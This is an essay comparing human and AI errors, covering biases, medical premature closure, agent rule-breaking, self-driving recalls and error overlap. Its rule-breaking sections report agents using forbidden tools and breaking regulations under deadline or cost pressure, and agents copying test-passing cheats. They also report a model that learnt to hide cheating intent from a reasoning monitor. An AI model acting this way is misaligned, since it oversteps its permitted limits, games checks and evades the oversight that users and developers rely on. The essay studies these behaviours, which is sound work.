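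GPT-4 accounted for base rates far better than doctors usually do. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 will get a false alarm and one will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Clinicians often overlook how rare the disease is and give a much higher figure. GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly in about 94 per cent of answers, whether the disease was rare or common.

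GPT-4 may have recognised the problem, which is a standard exercise in statistics textbooks. If so, the problem was rule-based for GPT-4, although it is knowledge-based for many doctors. The same possibility makes the framing result harder to interpret. Published accounts of framing experiments contain both people's answers and an explanation of why those answers are inconsistent, so a model could have learnt either the bias or its correction.

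Newly written scenarios reduce this problem. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 tests of 30 biases for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. In many of them, the model plays a manager choosing from a numbered list of options. The anchoring tests add an irrelevant number. For example, before the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, it is asked whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. If it then chooses a larger share than it does without that question, it has anchored.

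In October 2026, Kraishan, in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, used 30 of these scenarios to test whether reasoning reduces bias. He tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, in 12,350 runs. His score measures how far the irrelevant detail moved the answer:

bias score = (average answer with the detail − average answer without it) ÷ (number of options − 1)

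A positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of +0.16, or a shift of about 1.6 places on a list of eleven options. For framing, the average was −0.34, a larger shift in the opposite direction from people. Loss aversion, confirmation bias and persistence with a failing project also ran opposite to the human direction in every model, but with only five scenarios per bias, these reversals could be due to chance.

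In all four families, the reasoning models scored slightly worse than comparable models without reasoning, though chance could explain the difference. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned for longer, but the amounts of reasoning were modest. GPT-5.1 used about 120 tokens regardless of the limit Kraishan requested, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. A separate instruction to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, but only by about a tenth.

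Other researchers have reported mixed results on anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites two studies that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. It also cites a third, in which anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when the prompt told them to ignore the anchoring number. In medicine, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* found that GPT-4 was the most resistant of six models tested on 1,273 exam questions rewritten to provoke bias. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* later used the same questions to compare two open models with their reasoning versions, and found that reasoning did not protect them against bias.

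Anchoring is therefore a plausible inherited error, because the same trigger moves people and many models the same way, but nobody has traced it to a particular source. Reversed framing is also an error, since the answer depends on wording that should make no difference, but it is not inherited in any simple sense. Kraishan hypothesizes that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have made them overcorrect.

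A score of zero would not prove good judgement either. A program that chose option 6 every time would score zero on all of Kraishan's tests and would be useless to a manager. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the broader argument in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

### Diagnosing too soon

Premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information, is a well-known cause of diagnostic error among doctors. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives an example of the anchoring that can lead to it. A patient with a history of epilepsy collapses, and the heart tracing shows a complete heart block. If a model anchors on the epilepsy, it diagnoses a seizure and overlooks the tracing.

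In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct answer from 495 multiple-choice medical questions and told five models that they could decline to choose. The models still chose a wrong option in 53 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and question set. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often.

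In open conversation, the models were more cautious when a question sounded dangerous. Some patients' questions left out information a doctor would need. When these questions showed no sign of an emergency, such as one about recurrent hand tremors with no further context, the models answered too soon in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. When there were signs of urgency, they did so in only 5 to 36 per cent.

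Handler and colleagues did not give doctors the same tests, so the results don't show whether the models are worse than doctors. Doctors have sat many exams in which one option is always right, and some would probably pick the nearest option too. The study also uses a broad definition of premature closure. In one case, a five-year-old had clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Going along with a dangerous request is a different fault from stopping the search for a diagnosis too early.

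Evidence closer to the clinical meaning comes from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), which tested models on blood cancer cases. The models consistently found the right category of disease but failed to narrow it down to the subtype doctors need to act. Their most frequent errors included premature closure and ending the search after one satisfactory finding.

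A doctor might stop at the same point for other reasons, such as a full waiting room. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, which reports on an editorial in BMJ Quality and Safety, notes that human clinical bias can involve emotion and context, whereas a model's bias reflects statistical associations. Similar answers on a test therefore need not have the same cause. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models both tend to blame driverless cars. Human writing is an obvious possible source of the models' tendency, but the similarity alone does not establish that.

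Premature closure in AI systems likely stems in part from standard medical benchmarks, which reward a correct choice and leave little room for declining to answer. If developers train models to score highly on such tests, the models could learn to answer rather than decline without having copied any doctor's haste, and the error would then count as transformed.

Instructions to be cautious reduced wrong choices on unanswerable questions but did not eliminate them. When Handler and colleagues added a prompt encouraging the models to abstain if unsure, Grok 3's rate of wrong choices on one set of unanswerable questions fell from 75 to 29 per cent, but it also got fewer of the answerable questions right. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on answerable questions, but still chose a wrong option on 42 to 65 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

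## Do AI systems break rules as people do?

A nurse may have different reasons for giving a drug without scanning the patient's wristband. If everyone on the ward skips the scan at busy times and no manager objects, the violation is routine, a habit that saves effort. If the scanner is broken and the patient needs the drug now, the violation is situational, because she cannot both follow the rule and do her job. If she skips the scan because a fast round earns her a bonus, the violation is for gain. The usual pressures behind such violations are lack of time, rewards for results, and colleagues who do the same.

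The pressures that lead people to break rules may also affect a language model, even though it has no shift to finish, no salary and no wish to fit in. Its next action depends on the text it receives, and that text can contain a deadline, a sales target or a colleague's work.

### Gain for whom?

Leading models largely ignore the prospect of personal gain. In *GAIN*, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) gave crowdworkers 1,200 workplace dilemmas and gave seven language models most of the same dilemmas. In one, a company has a rule against building features for individual customers, but a large customer will leave unless it gets one. The person or model could follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior.

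With no added pressure, people broke the rule in 10.9 per cent of cases. When the dilemma offered them a personal benefit, such as a bonus for keeping the customer, they broke it in 20.1 per cent. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in only 0.6 to 4.0 per cent. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 usually broke the rules even without pressure, but did so less often when offered a personal benefit.

Nobody in the study could receive a real bonus, so the human figures may not match behaviour at work. The rules were also deliberately imperfect, and breaking one was sometimes sensible. Even so, breaking rules for personal gain is a good candidate for an error that AI systems remove.

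An agent may still break a rule to save its employer money. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a company's purchasing assistant and told them to keep costs down. Each model had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges, and a state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

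When the prompt stated the requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models always chose a certified supplier. When it added that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400, five models still always complied, but Gemini 3 Flash complied only 34 per cent of the time and Gemma 4 48 per cent. The fine equalled the saving from using an uncertified supplier, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule was cheaper on average. Gemini 3 Flash returned to full compliance when the fine was large and likely.

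People can react to fines in a similar way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study of day-care centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. In 96 per cent of the models' 6,743 cases of non-compliance, the response mentioned the regulation and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway, which meets the functional test for a violation.

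### Deadlines and blocked routes

Of the pressures from employees that Okamoto and colleagues tested, a deadline had the largest effect. When the rule was worded neutrally and the fine was small, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9 per cent of the time after an employee said the purchase was urgent. In these prompts, Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8 per cent of the time even without a deadline, but the deadline cut compliance from at least 84 per cent to 9 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 0 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

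The certified suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver and the others took two or three, so a model told to hurry may have had no lawful way to meet the deadline, like the nurse with the broken scanner. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5.

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models simulated jobs with two tools for the same task. The instructions forbade one tool as dangerous, and the researchers deliberately made the permitted one always return an error. A series of messages from increasingly senior staff then pressed the model to finish. In the version that tested time pressure, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour away.

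On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of scenarios without any of these messages and in 46.9 per cent by the end of the series. The rate rose from 2.2 to 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked directly, the models identified the tool as forbidden in over 99 per cent of cases, so failure to recognise the rule does not explain these results.

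Pressure may not account for the whole increase. A model had up to 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 by the end, so it also had more failed attempts with the permitted tool and more chances to use the forbidden one. Comparing these runs with equally long runs without pressure messages would separate the effect of pressure from that of run length. However, many of the forbidden calls came immediately after a message, which suggests that the messages had some effect of their own.

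*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) reports an experiment with a better control. Agents made business decisions in a simulated economy, and the researchers tightened one group's target every ten periods while keeping the control group's target within reach. In one setting, the cost target ended at 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. The control group never broke the law. The other group began breaking it only when no lawful choice could meet the target, and seven of the eight models then went from full compliance to violations in 90 to 100 per cent of decisions within a single phase. This sudden change looks like a situational violation, whereas people often slide into routine violations gradually.

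Pressure can also increase errors that only look like violations. In *BazaarBench* (2026), language-model agents traded with each other in a simulated marketplace. Sellers failed in 14 per cent of completed deals without a deadline and 19 per cent with one, though the rate did not rise in one of the three markets. In 161 of the 170 affected deals under the deadline, the seller had promised the same item to another buyer. That could be dishonesty, but it could also be a lapse, since the agents were making about a third more deals and had more promises to track.

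In *EAIR* (2026), groups of agents in a simulated company exceeded a cap on payments in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of these, several agents each made payments that were individually permitted but together broke the cap. This happened in 26 of 30 runs under strong pressure to meet performance targets and in 21 of 30 under mild pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents had access to the shared limit, so their failure to apply it could as easily be a mistake or a lapse as a violation.

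### Rewarding the wrong measure

People usually cut corners to save time or effort. An AI system can learn to cut corners without that motive, through reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines this as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write working programs and rewards it whenever a program passes a set of tests. The tests are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. In 1,000 attempts at a hard problem (the numbers are invented), the model writes 990 honest solutions, of which 10 pass. In the other 10 attempts, it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, and all 10 pass. Cheats are 1 per cent of the attempts but half of the rewarded ones. Training makes rewarded behaviour more probable, so the model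 will cheat more often in the next round. This can happen without any motive to save effort, and even if the cheat takes longer to write than an honest attempt.

Reward hacking is a transformed error because it comes from a designer's poor choice of what to measure. It counts as a violation only if the instructions forbid it. Penalising it during training may not stop it. Vaid cites research in which developers used a monitor to read a model's reasoning and penalised the model for cheating. The model kept cheating but learnt to write reasoning that hid its intention.

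### How cheating spreads between agents

In Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments, with about 20,000 agents, the instructions forbade cheating. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Under the rules, the agent could not tailor its code to the tests and had to report any task it could not complete as specified.

Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

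This comparison may exaggerate the teammate's influence. Agents probably cheated more on some problems than on others, and an agent working on one of those problems would have been more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat anyway. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the cheat in the record. In those experiments, 44 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained no cheat, and 96 per cent did when it contained one accepted cheat. The 44 per cent is well above the rate for lone agents, probably because these agents had read a sentence saying that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading only that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it.

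Vaid compares the results to research on social norms, in which people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. But a teammate's cheat also gives agents working code for a test that every honest solution fails. To separate the effect of approval from that of the code, Vaid kept the cheat the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

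Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82 per cent cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

Cheating did not persist as a person's habit might. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. However, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

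Susceptibility also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid cites a study by another team in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. Models may have inherited the tendency to follow a colleague's bad example from people, though nobody has traced it to human text or ratings. They also tend to imitate whatever solution their input contains, which could produce the same behavior without any sense of what the group tolerates.

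AI companies have also disclosed incidents outside such experiments in which agents exceeded their instructions.

### Rules of the road

Engineers can program a car never to exceed the speed limit, which would remove a violation that contributes to many crashes. But they may choose not to, for instance because they think a car driving more cautiously than surrounding traffic will hold up or surprise other drivers. In 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with its "Full Self-Driving" software. Fortune (2023) reported that the software did not always follow speed limits and could drive straight on from a turn-only lane. The article doesn't establish whether anyone intended either behaviour.

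Tesla clearly intended an earlier feature to break a traffic rule. From October 2020, the software could take a car through a junction with stop signs on every side at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop", including that the owner had switched the feature on and that the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla disabled the feature in a recall of 53,822 cars and knew of no collisions. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

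Many drivers do the same when a junction looks empty, which is a routine violation. The Tesla inherited the habit through its design. The car did what its program specified. The engineers who wrote the feature and the owner who switched it on made the decision to break the rule, which a driver would otherwise have made at the junction.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed school buses that had their lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had stopped or were stopping, then drove on because the software calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new method produced this result when it should not have. The company knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

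A person who drives past a school bus's stop arm to save time commits a violation. The Waymo error is closer to a rule-based mistake, because the software applied a sound rule against obstructing priority vehicles when another rule should have come first. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month, which it said happened after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) gives both sides' accounts.

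An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. A Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US transport accident investigators. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. This was a relocated error, since the remote assistant made a misjudgement that a driver might have made on the spot. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

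In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove into motorway construction zones six times because, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), they "did not recognize" the signs closing the ramps. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that seven cars in San Francisco drove between the cones into closed lanes because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. The San Francisco cases are harder to classify. A person who knowingly entered a closed lane to avoid a hazard would be committing a situational violation.

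On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways over a series of incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police "traffic break", in which a patrol car slows the traffic behind it. A human driver who recognised the patrol car would know that overtaking it was a violation. If the software classed it only as a slow vehicle, it misread the scene but made a reasonable plan based on that reading.

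| Case | Most likely class | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops | Violation by design, inherited by the car | The recall report, which describes the feature as intended |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Rule-based mistake | Whether the software still registered the stop arm as extended when the car moved off, and how it ranked the two rules |
| Waymo and a school bus, January 2026 | Relocated error | What the remote assistant could see before answering |
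| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Failure to recognise the signs | Whether the software detected the signs at all, or detected them and misread them |
| Closed lanes in San Francisco | Mistake or situational violation | Whether the software had classed the lanes as closed before the cars entered |
| Police traffic break | Undetermined | Whether the software had identified the vehicle ahead as a patrol car controlling traffic |

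Waymo probably holds most of the missing evidence, because it owns the cars and can examine what their software recorded.

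## Do people and AI systems fail on the same cases?

A machine that makes half as many errors as the person it replaces may have removed half of that person's errors and added none, or it may have removed nearly all of them and added new ones. Finding out which happened requires comparing the machine's errors with the person's case by case.

Suppose a person and a machine judge the same 1,000 cases. The person gets 100 wrong, the machine gets 50 wrong, and both get 30 of the same cases wrong. If the machine takes over, it removes 70 of the person's errors, repeats 30, and adds 20 on cases the person got right. The total falls by 50 per cent. We can calculate that fall from the two accuracy figures, but not the overlap, which could be anywhere from 0 to 50 cases.

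| Shared failures | Removed | New | Net fall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% | −0.07 |
| 5 | 95 | 45 | 50% | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | 20 | 50% | 0.36 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0.64 |

If the failures were independent, the machine would fail on 5 per cent of the person's 100 errors, so they would share only 5. The last column gives the error consistency, which applies Cohen's kappa to whether two judges are right or wrong on the same cases:

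kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The two agree on a case when both are right or both are wrong. With 30 shared failures, both are right on 880 cases and both are wrong on 30, so observed agreement is 0.91. Independent judges with the same accuracies would agree on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86 of cases. Kappa is therefore 0.05 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.36. Kappa is 0 when failures overlap no more than chance would produce and 1 when the two fail on exactly the same cases.

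Some of the 20 new failures may not be strictly new errors, because another competent person might have failed on those cases too. Replacing one person with another also exchanges some errors for others, so the overlap between two people's errors is a useful baseline for the overlap between a person's and a machine's.

### What hard cases do to the count

Difficulty alone can produce thirty shared failures instead of five, even if the machine learnt none of its errors from people. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 cases are blurred scans, and the person misreads 40 of them while the machine independently misreads 45. They will share about 60 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 30 failures. On the 940 clear scans, the person makes 60 errors and the machine makes 5, and they will probably share none.

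*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an early demonstration from software engineering, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each in 1986. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as theory predicts when some inputs are harder than others. A high kappa is therefore compatible with inheritance, but proving inheritance still requires a traceable human source.

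### Recognising objects in pictures

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency to test whether image-recognition networks use the same strategy as people. The paper used data from experiments in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

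On those pictures, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, it was 0.71. Two judges who are each right 75 per cent of the time would share 25 per cent of their errors by chance, about 30 per cent at a kappa of 0.07, and half at 0.33. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies. They also pointed out that two systems can make the same errors by different strategies, so shared errors do not show that the strategies are the same.

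Differences in accuracy can make people and machines look less alike than they are. In the table above, kappa cannot exceed 0.64, because a machine with 50 errors cannot share all 100 of the person's. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that this cap affected many published comparisons between people and machines. They also found that kappa is noisy. Its 95 per cent confidence interval can span 0.2 even with 400 pictures. Their reanalysis of a comparison of 52 networks still found that people resembled each other more than any network resembled them, but many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance.

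Newer networks have closed part of the gap. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average kappa of 0.43 between people on a wider set of distorted pictures. Kappa with people was 0.28 for OpenCLIP, a large model trained on web images, and 0.31 for Imagen, the previous record holder. Blurring the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP raised its kappa to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the human average.

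Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because it removes roughly the detail that human vision loses in a brief glimpse. Part of the rise may come from the machines' accuracy being closer to people's. Either way, the blur changed the pictures without adding human data, so the machines did not inherit the extra shared errors. The experiment also implies that very accurate machines will not fail as people do. As a machine's accuracy on these pictures approaches 100 per cent, its kappa with people approaches 0, because it has almost no errors left to share.

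### Radiologists and AI in breast screening

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI system with the first of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, using 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark. The women had 2,033 breast cancers, including those diagnosed between screenings. When the AI was set to raise false alarms at the same rate as the radiologists, it found 1,273 of the cancers and the first readers found 1,291, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the AI and the first readers disagreed on 23 per cent of the cancers.

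*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* gives the full count for 454 cancers in women who had previously had cancer in the other breast. The table shows this count next to the Danish numbers, which are approximate figures derived from the published totals.

| | Danish screening | Breast cancer survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist missed it (removed) | about 225 | 66 |
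| Both missed it (shared) | about 520 | 145 |
| Only the AI missed it (new) | about 240 | 38 |
| Shared misses expected by chance | about 280 | 85 |
| Kappa, among cancers only | about 0.5 | 0.54 |

If the AI had replaced the first reader in Denmark, the number of cancers missed at that step would have barely changed. But about 240 women whose cancers the first reader caught would have depended on the second reader to catch them, and about 225 other women would have been warned earlier.

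The Danish comparison probably favours the radiologists. Women had further tests only if the radiologists recalled them, so when the AI alone flagged a real tumour, the flag counted as a false alarm unless doctors diagnosed the tumour within two years. When Kühl and colleagues included cancers found at the next screening or in later years, the AI had flagged 35.1 per cent of all the cancers and the first readers 31.5 per cent. Some of those later-found cancers may not have existed at the time of the first mammogram, so neither figure fairly measures what a reader could have seen.

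The AI and the radiologists also tended to miss tumours of different sizes. The Danish first readers found more of the cancers up to 10 millimetres across (394, compared with 347 for the AI), while the AI found more of those between 21 and 50 millimetres (211, compared with 174). *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* reports the same pattern in 26 cancers on which people and AI disagreed. The median size was 9 millimetres for the cancers that the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those that people missed. It is surprising that people missed larger tumours than the AI did, and it suggests that size is a poor guide to what radiologists find difficult.

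Many of the shared misses may have been invisible on the mammogram. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers that radiologists had missed in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI marked the right place in only three. Nine of the 18 were detected by magnetic resonance imaging, which can reveal tumours that an X-ray doesn't show. In seven of the 18, the AI gave at least an intermediate risk score but marked the wrong part of the breast. A count based on scores alone might credit the AI with finding some of these seven cancers.

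### Errors that language models share

Two language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard with four-option questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. When both models were wrong, pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

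Kappa counts two models' wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, such as B and C when the right answer is A. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigned to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Hard questions don't seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on them.

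Agreement on wrong answers has several possible causes. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so a 33 per cent baseline is probably too low. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case good models will agree on the true answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for answer-key errors in a study of 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. The models erred in the same direction on the same items, and removing the 5.5 per cent of items with doubtful answers made little difference. Training on similar text or the way the questions were written could explain the pattern.

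Three studies from 2026 suggest that stronger models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that all 15 models in one group of leading systems failed the same 16 of 480 questions, far more than the overlap between pairs of models would predict. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

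### Using a second reader as a check

Shared failures limit how much a second opinion can help. Suppose the person and the machine in the first example both judge every case, and a flawless arbiter settles their disagreements. The 30 cases that both get wrong will still get through, because the arbiter reviews only disagreements. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be only five.

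Real arbitrators also make mistakes. In Denmark, the first reader and the AI together flagged about 1,520 of the cancers, roughly as many as two radiologists and an arbitrator found in practice. To match that result, an arbitrator would have had to accept every correct flag from the AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested arbitration with 22 human readers and data from 50,000 British women. Results with AI as the second reader were no worse than with two human readers, within the study's margin. The arbitrators overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its correct warnings about cancers that doctors diagnosed only later.

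Different errors are useful only if somebody can tell whose answer to trust, and this is difficult outside medicine too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of three people judged 62.5 per cent of items correctly and an AI judged 65.3 per cent correctly, but they failed on different items. Always choosing the right one of the two would have added more than ten percentage points, but the methods the researchers tried for choosing between them added little overall.

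A person may be a better check on a language model than a second model is. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 medical cases in which doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other. For 98.4 per cent of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

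Model judges also overrate models that resemble them. If a judge would have given the same wrong answer, it marks that answer as correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark written answers without an answer key. It marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41 per cent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

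A person's answer and a model's can also stop being independent once either is given the other's. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial with doctors. The model listed all of the doctor's diagnoses in 3 per cent of cases when it answered first, and in 48 per cent when it answered after the doctor. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model.

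An audit of whether a clinician and a model make the same errors needs a large sample. In an example from Amoei and colleagues, the clinician errs in 9.5 per cent of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5 per cent. Chance would produce about seven shared errors, but the hospital finds 15. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and treating the audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that threshold. With about seven shared errors expected, the interval is so wide that a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits of 1,000 cases. Even with 20,000 cases, they would pass only 60 per cent of audits.

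### Errors that people rarely make

Fabricated sources are the clearest new error of language models. A model may supply a plausible author, title and year for an article that does not exist. An honest person citing from memory may get the year wrong or confuse two papers, but would rarely invent a whole article. The model generates real and invented references by the same process of choosing probable words, so both look equally plausible. Readers can catch the invented ones by looking them up, but not by judging whether they look right.

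Self-driving and driver-assistance systems sometimes brake hard for no visible reason, which can cause the car behind to run into them. The IEEE Spectrum article by a former NHTSA adviser that also covers the Cruise bus crash reports that nobody had foreseen this "phantom braking." By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models. Experts at first blamed drivers for following too closely, and the cause was still unknown when the article appeared. We can't calculate a rate from the complaints alone because they don't include how far the cars had driven. A test made up of past human crashes would miss some new errors like this one, because it would not include an empty road in good weather.

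Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such oddities show AI mistakes differ in kind from human ones. People usually err at the edge of their knowledge. Their mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. That person will often admit to not knowing calculus. Tiredness and distraction also make mistakes more likely in predictable ways. Societies have built checks around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and counting surgical instruments.

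According to Schneier and Sanders, language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, evenly across subjects, and with full confidence. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats, so a manager who sees it handle the hard part of a business plan can't assume it will get the easy part right. Schneier and Sanders conclude that people need new checks, such as asking a model the same question in several forms and combining the answers. They concede that some of models' odd behavior resembles people's. The wording of a question also changes people's answers in opinion polls, and some of the tricks that make models break their rules resemble those fraudsters use on people.

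Different models often fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong answers, which would seldom happen if their errors were random. To some extent, they also fail on the questions that people find hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, the model Aya Expanse 32B solved 46.8 per cent of the puzzles on which all three human judgements were correct, but 17.8 per cent of those on which all three were wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models had trouble with the same everyday reasoning problems, including pairs of problems that differed by a single word.

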